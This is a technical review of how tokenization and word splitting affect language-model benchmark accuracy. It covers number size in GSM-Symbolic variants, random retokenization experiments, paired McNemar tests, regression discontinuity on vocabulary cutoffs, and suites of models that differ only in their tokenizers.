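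Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 originals, which may happen to be easier than their variants. A single regression for all 20 models, with random slopes for models and templates, could test the average decline directly.

### What the size of the numbers explains

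Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found that those in the variants tended to be larger, a statistically significant difference. To test whether this affected the scores, they added a measure of number size to the regression, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a problem. For a problem with the numbers 5, 12 and 300, the sum is 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.48, or 4.26, and making one number ten times larger adds 1. For phi-2, each increase of 1 in this sum multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76.

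Larger numbers significantly lowered the scores of four of the eight models. With number size held fixed, changing the problem no longer had a significant effect on four models, including three of those affected by larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues therefore say that number size explains the significant effect in half of the cases.

The change in the logarithm of the odds ratio is a better measure of how much of the effect number size explains than a loss of significance is. The log odds ratio shrinks by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and by 40% for Mistral, but only by about a fifth for Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B Instruct and phi-2, even though the effect lost significance for both Gemma models and not for phi-2. It barely changes for Mathstral and grows slightly for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Number size therefore explains a substantial part of the effect for two models and a minor part, or none,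 for the other six.

Whether to adjust for number size depends on the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated the variants in a way that made the numbers larger, so number size is a mediator of the total effect of using the new problems, and an estimate of that effect would leave it unadjusted. Adjusting makes sense when testing whether models had memorized the originals or can't reason, because larger numbers are a rival explanation.

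The wording of the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight models with four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two that asked for Python code. For five models, the decline was not significant with any of the four prompts. With the code prompts, where a Python interpreter did the arithmetic, number size had no significant effect on any model. A model that does better with an interpreter may be weak at arithmetic rather than at reasoning. But the two ordinary-language prompts lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 21% and 16%, partly because it often gave no answer.

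All 20 models have at most 27 billion parameters, and none is recent. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a fuller regression to study how maths ability transfers between languages. The regression has random intercepts for model families, models, languages, templates and each combination of model and language. The intercept for each combination allows a model to be unusually weak in one language, much as a model in the tokenizer comparison may have learned unusually little about one item.

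Długosz and colleagues chose logarithms to measure number size partly because tokenizers split longer numbers into more pieces, and they also expected larger numbers to be less common in training text. The regression can show that problems with larger numbers are harder for a model but, as with the penalties for split words, it can't show why. The cause could be the splitting, the rarity of the numbers or the arithmetic.

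## Changing the segmentation while the text stays the same

Retokenization estimates the effect of segmentation by testing a single model twice. Researchers encode the same text with different tokens from the model's vocabulary and score the model on the same items again. The words, their rarity and the knowledge needed to answer all stay the same, so item difficulty can't explain a change in the score. Comparing models with different tokenizers is a weaker test, because the models may also differ in knowledge relevant to an item.

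### Producing other token sequences

A language model's input is a list of token numbers, so researchers can bypass the tokenizer and supply their own list. The simplest alternative is character-level tokenization, which splits *martial* into seven letters.

Random tokenization picks one of the many token sequences that spell the text. Zheng and colleagues do this separately for each canonical token, with every sequence that spells the token equally likely. Suppose a vocabulary contains *hide*, *ide*, *hi*, *id*, *de* and the four single letters. Seven sequences then spell *hide*. Four begin with *h*, two begin with *hi*, and one is the whole word, so the algorithm picks *h* as the first piece with probability 4/7. One of the four sequences that begin with *h* continues with *ide*, so the algorithm picks *ide* next with probability 1/4. The sequence *h·ide* therefore has probability 4/7 ×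 1/4 = 1/7, the same as each of the other six.

Simpler methods are more likely to produce some token sequences than others. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one that repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones. This method can't turn *revolution* into *re·vol·ution* unless the vocabulary also contains *revol* or *volution*.

Ghosh and Jyothi draw from all the sequences that spell the whole text, so their method can also move existing boundaries. It could turn *g·enders* into *gender·s*, one of the changes that Pawar and colleagues suggested. The method of Zheng and colleagues can't make this change because it only adds boundaries.

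Both methods split far more English words than an ordinary tokenizer does. Six of the seven sequences for *hide* split the word, and a longer word has many more sequences of short pieces than of long ones. For milder changes, researchers can apply the tokenizer's merges as usual but skip each one with a fixed probability. Zheng and colleagues tried nine probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that scores generally fell as the pieces became smaller.

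Researchers also have to decide which part of the prompt to retokenize. Ghosh and Jyothi retokenized the instruction and the answer options along with the question. Scores can then fall because the model misreads the instruction, which would affect every item. Keeping the instruction's canonical tokenization would match the claim about broken words more closely, since Pawar and colleagues measured only the item's own text.

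### McNemar's test

Suppose researchers score 1,000 items with canonical tokens and again with an alternative segmentation:

| | Right with alternative tokens | Wrong with alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right with canonical tokens | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong with canonical tokens | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed a test for such tables in 1947. It ignores the 870 items with the same result in both conditions, because they don't favour either one. If the segmentation made no difference, each of the other 130 items would be equally likely to change in either direction, so about 65 would change each way. The test statistic is

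(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 6.92,

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.009. This is an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, calculates the exact probability as if tossing a coin for each changed item. Both methods give about 0.011 here.

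An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from different items. The standard error of the difference is then 1.8 percentage points, and the p-value is 0.10. It is larger because the unpaired test counts variation in item difficulty as noise, even though both conditions share the same items. The paired standard error is

√( 80 + 50 − (80 − 50)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000,

or 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 2,600 items in each condition. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a tutorial, likewise recommends McNemar's test over a comparison of two proportions.

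Pairing helps most when few answers change. If the model answered 160 items correctly only with canonical tokens and 130 only with the alternative, accuracy would still fall by 3 points, but the p-value would be 0.08.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. In one case, storing part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 items. That loss is more than four standard errors in the paired analysis, but less than two in an analysis that treats the scores as independent. They used a one-sided test because they only wanted to detect losses. A test of segmentation should be two-sided, because splitting words sometimes improves accuracy.

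With several datasets, one can add up the changed items from all of them and run a single test. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, this was the most powerful method when the damage affected every task, but a test based on the largest standardized drop worked better when only one task was affected.

### Reruns and repeated segmentations

A model's answers can change even when the tokens stay the same. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command and a temperature of 0, and 1.31% of the items changed between right and wrong. Using different hardware or software, which in theory should not affect the answers, changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the items. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

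In the example with 1,000 items, reruns alone might therefore account for 13 to 28 of the 130 changes. Such changes should go in both directions equally often, so they don't create a false loss of accuracy, but they make a real loss harder to detect and inflate any measure that counts changed answers. Researchers can find out how many there are by running the canonical version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference between the two runs is zero.

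Random segmentation adds noise of its own. One draw may break the most important name in a question into single letters, while another leaves it nearly whole. Averaging over several draws reduces this noise. If each item receives k random segmentations, then

variance of the average difference = ( variance between items + variance between draws / k ) / n.

Suppose the variance between items is 0.05 and the variance between draws is 0.08. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points for one draw per item and 0.8 points for five. More draws can't reduce it below 0.7 points, because they don't add new items.

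*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much averaging can help when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points for a significant result between two models with about 50% accuracy. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

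Testing 1,000 items under five segmentations gives 5,000 results, but these are not independent because each item contributes five of them. Researchers should first average each item's results across segmentations, then use a paired t-test to compare these averages with the items' results under the canonical segmentation. Kaplan handles paraphrases of the same question similarly, by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

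### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks. This table gives scores with canonical tokens and with random tokens for five of the benchmarks, followed by the average share of the canonical score that each model kept over all 20:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.8 → 79.8 | 86.2 → 67.0 | 71.0 → 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 → 81.2 | 82.0 → 70.3 | 73.9 → 50.8 |
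| ARC Challenge | 86.4 → 84.6 | 76.2 → 62.1 | 77.0 → 39.6 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 → 69.0 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 70.0 → 47.8 |
| DROP | 88.2 → 87.4 | 88.8 → 88.2 | 77.0 → 71.4 |
| Share kept, random tokens | 93.4% | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Share kept, single characters | 90.8% | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Qwen kept more than nine tenths of its score even when it received the text letter by letter. If splitting most of the words in a prompt lowers Qwen's score so little, the few split words in an ordinary English question probably lower it even less. This assumes that familiar splits do no more harm than unfamiliar ones.

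The share of its score that a model keeps overstates its robustness on questions whose answers it can guess. BoolQ questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Llama kept 78% of its BoolQ score, but its lead over guessing fell by more than half, from 36.2 points to 17.0.

Pawar and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ and GSM8K. They found a significant link between the contextual penalty and Qwen's errors on BoolQ but not on GSM8K. Under random segmentation, however, Qwen's score fell slightly more on GSM8K (6.1 points) than on BoolQ (5.0), so the missing link doesn't show that segmentation has no effect on GSM8K. The maths problems may contain too few split words for a comparison of right and wrong answers to detect the effect.

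### Better scores with other tokens

Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a different segmentation would help, and found the largest gain in arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes *100·000·0*. Grouping them from the right gives *1·000·000*, which matches the way people write thousands and millions. On 1,000 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers, this change raised Llama's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. With that many questions, a gain of 33.7 points is statistically significant no matter how many individual answers changed in each direction.

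Splitting text into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at finding words whose first letters form a given acronym from 49.7% to 57.4%, so the canonical segmentation isn't always the best one for a trained model. We can't tell from these results how often another segmentation would be better, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that seemed likely to benefit and reported the results only for Llama.

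The arithmetic result also shows why token count is a poor measure of bad splitting. A ten-digit number has four tokens whether its digits are grouped from the left or the right, but accuracy nearly doubles when only the boundaries move.

### Instruction tuning and apparent misspellings

The three models in the main experiment had all undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and responses. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which lack this training, could not handle character-level input. One base model, asked for a recipe, produced phrases such as "tio hear tio hear". At most 32% of the words in the tested base models' output were common English words. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning.

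To find the cause, they trained a small Llama model on instructions in several ways. Using a template to separate the request from the response was crucial. With the usual chat template, 79% of the output words were common English words, compared with only 7% without any template. A plain question-and-answer template also worked.

Two further tests suggest that the base models understood the input. When asked to repeat a word given letter by letter, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were right 91% and 92% of the time. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, with the correctly spelled word divided into letters, they scored 48% and 56%, close to guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat unusual segmentations as misspellings. The base model continues the text in the same style, and the instruction-tuned model writes a normal answer.

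A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret if the model treats a retokenized question as if it were full of typos, because the experiment then partly measures how well the model handles typos. Words that the tokenizer normally splits, such as *b·ury* for Phi, give the model no reason to treat them as misspelled.

### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tasks, averaging the results over five random segmentations. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its canonical score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Llama's loss under random segmentation was about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the tasks and sampling methods also differ.

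Larger Qwen3 models lost less. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, the loss fell from 21.1% for the 4B model to 16.2% for the 14B model. This suggests today's leading models may be even less sensitive, but neither study tested models of that size.

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost as finely as possible. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid token sequences with Qwen's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. On the Gujarati version of the ARC science questions, random segmentation lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. Qwen's smaller loss doesn't show that splitting Gujarati words is harmless, because its tokenizer had already split them and random segmentation could change little.

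To check whether the extra length explains the losses, they also repeated the ARC test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. They concluded that the gap largely persisted. It remained in many languages, including Hungarian (78.9% to 71.1%) and Hindi (66.9% to 62.5%), but nearly disappeared in English (88.0% to 87.9%). The average loss over the 24 languages listed was 2.8 points. The scores appear to be from Qwen, which lost an average of 6.5 points on ARC without the length limit, so less than half of the gap remained. The test doesn't separate length from segmentation, because limiting the length probably also reduces the number of new boundaries.

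A few texts had valid token sequences slightly shorter than the canonical one, which gave a rare chance to test whether joining pieces helps. It mostly didn't. German accuracy was 76.7% with the shorter sequences and 83.0% with the canonical ones, while Croatian accuracy was 67.8% with the shorter sequences and 77.3% with the canonical ones. But the shorter-sequence scores cover only the items that have such a sequence, so the two scores for each language come from different sets of items.

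### Do fragmented questions suffer more?

Ghosh and Jyothi used logistic regression to test whether questions with more tokens per word are more sensitive to retokenization. The outcome variable was whether the model answered an ARC question correctly with non-canonical tokens. The predictors were whether it answered correctly with canonical tokens and the question's number of canonical tokens per word.

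For English, answering a question correctly with canonical tokens multiplied the odds of answering it correctly with other tokens by about 31 (coefficient 3.42). Fragmentation had a coefficient of −1.11 (p = 0.021), so one extra token per word would cut the odds to about a third. English questions rarely differ by that much, and a difference of 0.2 tokens per word multiplies the odds by 0.80. The fragmentation coefficient was −0.97 for Chinese but only −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque.

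This regression has the problem that retokenization was meant to solve. The researchers assigned the new segmentations at random, but not the number of canonical tokens per word. Questions with more tokens per word tend to have rarer words, and a model may have barely managed to answer them correctly, so any disturbance could make it answer incorrectly. Whether the model was right once with canonical tokens is too crude a measure of difficulty to rule this out. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study doesn't isolate why some languages and models are more robust than others.

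### Short answers and multiple choice

The two studies disagree about which kind of task suffers more. These are the average losses under random segmentation, as a share of the canonical score:

| Study | Model | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 24.6% | 28.8% |
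| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer recovers because it can read its own output, which consists of canonical tokens. But their evidence for a difference is weak, because the losses vary so much between benchmarks that none of their three differences is statistically significant when the benchmarks are treated as the sample.

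The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Ghosh and Jyothi had only two short-answer tasks, MGSM and MLQA, and in MLQA the model has to copy the answer from a passage. Zheng and colleagues had nine, including several on which Qwen and Llama lost almost nothing. On GSM8K, the task most like MGSM, their models lost 7.0%, 14.3% and 31.3%, about as much as on multiple-choice tasks. Guessing also limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall, which could help explain the smaller multiple-choice losses in Ghosh and Jyothi's results, but not the larger ones in Zheng and colleagues' results. Gemma is an exception to Ghosh and Jyothi's pattern, since it lost only 7.9% on MGSM, less than on three of the four multiple-choice tasks.

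### Sequences the model never saw

The main objection to retokenization is that it gives the model token sequences that almost never occurred in training, whereas ordinary splits such as *b·ury* are familiar. The loss of accuracy therefore includes harm from the unfamiliar input as well as any harm from splitting the word, and only the harm from splitting matters for words that are ordinarily split.

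Steger and colleagues provide evidence that unfamiliarity with the segmentation accounts for much of the loss. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, the model scored 94.0% on canonical questions and 29.8 points less on randomly segmented ones. After training on one kind of random segmentation instead, it scored 96.2% on canonical questions and only 0.6 points less on random ones. But small tokens make letters easier to identify, so the result may not hold for tasks that depend on the meaning of words.

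They found a weaker version of the same pattern on more ordinary tasks, without changing the model. They gave Llama 8B ten solved examples before each question. When the examples were segmented canonically, segmenting the question randomly lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 78.1% to 71.3%. When the examples were segmented randomly, it lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 75.2%. On a test of common sense, the gap closed because the randomly segmented examples lowered accuracy on canonically segmented questions from 68.3% to 62.3%.

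In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment, by contrast, training on varied segmentations did not narrow the accuracy gap between canonical and random segmentations. They trained Qwen3 on English ARC questions, each in up to 30 segmentations, and tested it on the multilingual version of ARC. The best version of the training raised accuracy on random segmentations from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on canonical tokens rose too, so the relative loss from random segmentation was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after. They call this training an effective mitigation, but it raised scores without narrowing the gap. Training on 30 canonical copies widened the gap to 9.4%, so varied segmentations helped only in comparison with canonical training. The training set had only 1,116 questions, which may have been too few for the model to get used to new segmentations.

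Retokenization probably overstates the harm that ordinary splits do when the model reads a question, because the new splits are unfamiliar to the model. But it can't set an upper limit on the harm from a tokenizer's vocabulary. Splitting may also have left gaps in what the model learned during training, and splitting the text differently afterwards neither reveals nor repairs them.

Researchers could make the test more realistic by splitting only one important word in each question into two common pieces. As a control, they could split an unimportant word in the same question instead. Both versions would be equally unfamiliar to the model, so a larger drop in score from splitting the important word would suggest that the model had trouble with the word itself.

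### Rewriting program code

*TokDrift* avoids unfamiliar segmentations by changing a program's text in ways that don't affect what the program does, such as adding a space or renaming a variable from *sortedLst* to *sorted_lst*. The tokenizer processes the new text as usual, so the model receives canonical tokens. In one example, a model translating a program received *.factorial* as *.factor·ial* and made a mistake. With a space after the full stop, *factorial* became a single token and the translation was correct.

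The study applied 24 such rules to eight benchmarks and tested nine models. It measured sensitivity, the share of altered programs for which the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sensitivity averaged 9.3% for the renaming rules and 8.3% for the spacing rules. Accuracy changed much less because many of these changes cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.3, depending on the rule. The largest loss for a single model was 8.3 points, when Llama 8B received Java code with a space added after each operator.

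Sensitivity therefore measures how unstable the answers are, but not how much splitting lowers the score. Without a control that reruns the same condition, it also counts answers that would have changed anyway. Kübler and colleagues' figures of 1.3% to 2.8% roughly indicate what share these make up, although rounding errors have more chances to change the result in long programs.

The weakness of this design is that the new text may be unfamiliar even if its segmentation is canonical. In Java code on GitHub, a pair of empty brackets occurs 144 million times without a space inside and 195,000 times with one. *TokDrift* suggests that models do worse on the rarer forms, but rarity doesn't explain the differences in accuracy well. Adding a space between a closing bracket and a full stop produced the rarest form relative to the original, but lowered average accuracy on Java by only 0.2 points.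 Adding a space between a full stop and a name produced a much more common form, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. That change often alters how the tokenizer splits the name, as in the *factorial* example.

The study also compared programs where a renaming rule changed how names were split with programs where it didn't. For the largest Qwen model, renaming changed 10.6% of the answers in the first group and 6.6% in the second. The other two large models showed similar differences. The second group is a rough control for the change in the text, so new splits may account for the extra 4 percentage points. But the groups contain different programs, and longer programs with more names are more likely to fall in the first. Applying two rules to the same program, one that changes the splits and one that doesn't, would remove this difference and allow a paired test.

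## Effects fixed when the model is trained

Retokenization can't show how a model would have turned out if it had been trained with a single token for a given word. Estimating this vocabulary effect requires a separate experimental design.

Comparing split words with whole words in the same model would confound the effect of splitting with that of word frequency. Training a second model with one more vocabulary entry would be expensive. Lesci and colleagues add that retraining would estimate the average effect for models of that kind, not the effect in the particular model being studied.

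### A cutoff in the merge order

Lesci and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a 1960 design from educational research. For example, a university might give a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80 points. Applicants with 79 and 80 points are nearly equal in ability, so a sudden difference in their later results probably comes from the scholarship.

Byte-pair encoding creates a similar cutoff. It adds tokens one at a time, which ranks the candidates, and the developer stops after the first K. If K is 32,000, nothing distinguishes candidate 32,000 from candidate 32,001 except that the first gets into the vocabulary. Developers rarely publish the rest of the ranking, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models. They built a vocabulary of 320,000 tokens to find out which tokens would have come next, and cut it off at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000.

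For each candidate, they measured the log-probability that the model gives to its characters, averaged over the places where those characters occur in a held-out set of 10,000 documents. If the candidate is outside the vocabulary, this is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. They then fitted

log-probability = α + β × rank / 1,000 + ψ × W + error,

where W is 1 for candidates inside the vocabulary and 0 for those outside. The slope β captures any gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff, which is the estimated effect.

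In an invented example, the log-probability falls by 0.1 for every 1,000 ranks. Candidates within 2,500 ranks of the cutoff average −7.5 inside the vocabulary and −10.5 outside it. The groups are 2,500 ranks apart on average, which accounts for 0.25 of the gap of 3. The regression attributes the other 2.75 to having a token.

The design relies on a continuity assumption, which is that the candidates' expected log-probability would change smoothly across the cutoff if the tokenizer had admitted none of them, and also if it had admitted all of them. This would fail if some other property of the candidates changed abruptly at K, or if the developer chose K after seeing which words the model predicted well. Neither seems likely, because merge frequency declines gradually and the developer sets the vocabulary size in advance.

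The regression also assumes that admitting one candidate doesn't affect the others. This fails when one token is part of another, as *he* is part of *hello*, so Lesci and colleagues left out tokens contained in larger ones.

The researcher must also decide how far from the cutoff to look. A wider window includes more candidates, but they are less alike, and the estimate depends more on the straight line being correct. Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 candidates for their main results. The estimate was unstable with windows smaller than 500 and became stable with at least 1,000 candidates on each side. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve gave similar estimates.

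### The effect on a word's probability

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the natural log-probability was −7.72 (a typical probability of about 1 in 2,250) for candidates with their own token and −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000) for those without. This difference of 2.88 means that having a token made the same characters about 17 times as probable.

The effect was 2.51 nats with WordPiece, another method of building a vocabulary. It fell to about 1 nat in the largest model (850 million parameters) but was nearly the same in a model with 340 million, so we can't assume that it keeps shrinking as models grow. Even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, though.

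More training did not remove the effect either. An untrained model gives all 32,000 tokens roughly the same probability, so needing a second token lowers a word's log probability by about 10.4 nats (the natural logarithm of 32,000). In the small model, the effect fell sharply during the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew until training ended at step 50,000.

The effect was weaker with the vocabulary of 8,000. Lesci and colleagues suggest that words near that cutoff are more common than words near the cutoff of a larger vocabulary, so the model gets more training in predicting them in pieces. If so, splitting a common word does less harm than splitting a rarer one.

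These results are the best evidence that a missing vocabulary entry has a causal effect, but the outcome is the probability of a word, not benchmark accuracy. They concern words that the model has to produce, whereas Pawar and colleagues measured split words in the input. A model might process *bury* correctly in a question and still be less likely to write it. The effect could matter directly on tests that compare the probabilities of the answer options, because a disadvantage of 1 nat could change the answer if the right option has a split word and a wrong one doesn't.

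The estimate also applies only to candidates near the cutoff, which are common enough to have almost made it into the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues think it extends further, because their fitted lines are almost flat. But a flat line over a few thousand ranks is weak evidence about a name like *Praskalo*, which is much rarer. A token for such a name would probably be under-trained, like *SolidGoldMagikarp*, so for very rare words, having a token might be worse than being split.

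### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Measuring accuracy directly requires several models that differ only in their tokenizers. Changing the tokenizer replaces thousands of vocabulary entries at once, so this method estimates the effect of choosing one tokenizer over another, not the effect of adding a single word.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models using the tokenizers of well-known models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. The models have the same architecture and were trained on about 100 billion tokens of the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Their random starting values also match, so a token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same vector in each of those models.

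One of the tokenizers, ByT5's, divides all text into single bytes, so every English word of two or more letters is split. The model trained with it still answered 80% of the suite's 264 unaltered questions correctly on average, compared with 84% for all 14 models. It also had the fewest parameters and was trained on the least text, because its 100 billion tokens covered 100 gigabytes, while the same number of tokens from the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, covered 477. Splitting every word evidently doesn't stop a model from answering easy questions. But Altıntaş and colleagues had picked questions that most of the models answered correctly, which limits how much scores could differ between tokenizers.

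Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, used 48 more varied benchmarks in nine languages. They tested 159 models from three suites. Within each suite, the models differ mainly in their tokenizers:

| Suite | Models | Parameters | Gap between best and worst average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14 | 1.3 to 2.3 billion | 3.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the language |
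| TIMTC (English only) | 45 | about 350 million | 5.0 points |
| VISTA | 100 | about 130 or 350 million | 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on language and size |

The choice of tokenizer thus seems to change average scores by a few points. But the gap between the best and worst models exaggerates the typical difference, because it grows with the number of models compared. For 14 models, the gap is usually about 3.4 standard deviations. The gap in TokSuite, averaged over the five languages, was 4.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

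Some of the differences between the smaller models are probably due to chance. The VISTA models with 130 million parameters averaged between 26.2% and 28.1% on the Thai benchmarks, where guessing would score 26.4%.

### From thousands of items to 14 models

Pawar and colleagues compared items, so they had hundreds or thousands of penalties per dataset. A property of a whole tokenizer, such as its fertility, has one value per model. In TokSuite, a test of whether fertility predicts accuracy therefore has 14 observations. Adding questions would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't increase the number of tokenizers.

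With 14 models, a test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.7 or stronger. The test will usually miss weaker correlations, and a large correlation can arise by chance.

Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 tokenizer metrics. When they pooled all three suites, 19 of the metrics correlated significantly but weakly with task scores. The strongest correlation was 0.27, for the number of tokens that begin with a space, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

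Fertility, measured in tokens per byte, had a correlation of 0.07 with scores. Models whose tokenizers split text more finely tended to have slightly higher scores, the opposite of what the hypothesis about broken words predicts. The correlation was no longer significant when tasks on which most models were close to guessing were excluded. Model size alone explained 10.9% of the variation in scores, and adding fertility raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

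The p-values in the pooled analysis are probably too small. They imply a sample of several thousand task scores, but these scores aren't independent, because all the scores of one model depend on the same tokenizer. Clustered standard errors would correct for this. The problem doesn't weaken the main conclusion that the correlations are too weak and inconsistent to be useful.

A strong correlation in a single suite of models can mislead. Lopardo and colleagues devised a metric for how well a token's edges match natural breaks in the text. Among the TokSuite models, its correlation with English performance was −0.85, stronger than that of any existing metric. Models with more natural tokens therefore did worse, contrary to the metric's purpose. With so few models, a correlation must reach nearly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 29 metrics, so this one would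 pass. But in VISTA the metric had no significant correlation in any language, and the sign varied between languages.

This doesn't show that splitting words is harmless. A vocabulary of fixed size can keep one word whole only by leaving out another token, so losses on some items may cancel gains on others in the benchmark average.

Neither study analyzed results item by item, but the same suites could be used to do so. A mixed-effects model could compare the 14 TokSuite models on the same items. This would be a cleaner comparison than one between Phi and Qwen, because the tokenizers came from elsewhere and all the models were trained on the same mix of text.

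### Vocabulary size and parameter count

A larger vocabulary splits fewer words, but it also makes the model bigger. Each token needs a vector for reading and, in these models, a separate one for writing:

embedding parameters = 2 × vocabulary size × length of each vector.

The larger VISTA models represent tokens with vectors of 1,024 numbers. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens takes 17 million parameters, and one of 98,304 takes 201 million. With byte-pair encoding, the average English score rose from 39.6% with the smaller vocabulary to 41.7% with the larger one. The score could have risen because the tokenizer splits fewer words or because the model has 184 million more parameters. In TokSuite, the vocabulary alone raises the total from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

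When models with different vocabulary sizes are trained on the same number of tokens, those with larger vocabularies are also trained on more text, because their tokens are longer. Using the same amount of text instead would give the models with smaller vocabularies more training steps, so the amount of text, the number of steps, or both must differ.

Whether to hold the parameter count fixed depends on which effect is being estimated. A developer choosing a vocabulary size wants the total effect, which includes the effect of the parameters that a larger vocabulary adds. In a test of whether splitting words lowers scores, the parameter count is a confounder, because vocabulary size affects both the number of split words and the model's capacity.

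Vocabulary size doesn't predict scores consistently. In TokSuite, its correlation with performance was significant only for Italian (0.81) after correction for the five languages tested. The tokenizers of XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma all have about 250,000 tokens, but the models trained with them are spread across the ranking. Across all the VISTA models, the correlation was 0.13 and not significant.

### Training the same model again

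Two models with the same tokenizer, architecture and training text still end up different, because training starts from random values and usually processes the text in a random order. A comparison of two tokenizers with one model each can't separate the tokenizer from this luck. If researchers train r models with each tokenizer and test all of them on the same n items, then

variance of the difference = 2 × variance between runs / r + variance between items / n.

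Adding items reduces only the last part.

*Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* shows how much the choice of tokenizer can matter. Tagalog marks some verb forms by inserting letters into the root, so *sulat* (write) becomes *sumulat* (wrote). Byte-pair encoding joins only neighbouring symbols, so it cannot recover *sulat* from *sumulat*. The study built a tokenizer that removes *um* and outputs *sulat* followed by a marker. It trained small translation models with this tokenizer and with ordinary byte-pair encoding, three times each, at three levels of tokens per character.

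The table gives the gain over byte-pair encoding in chrF++, a translation score from 0 to 100. The study calculated the first interval by resampling the test sentences. The second interval is based on the spread of the three runs per tokenizer, assuming the runs are independent. It is centred on the gains in whole-test scores (0.91, 1.19 and 3.45), which differ slightly from the gains in the table.

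| Tokens per character | Gain | 95% interval, same models on other sentences | 95% interval, newly trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.319 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.01 | −4.1 to 6.0 |
| 0.379 | 1.49 | 1.29 to 1.69 | −4.4 to 6.7 |
| 0.438 | 3.40 | 3.21 to 3.58 | 0.1 to 6.8 |

The first interval, which is based on the sentences alone, leaves no doubt about any of the three gains for these particular models. Testing whether the tokenizer is better requires the second interval, and by that standard the first two gains could easily be luck.

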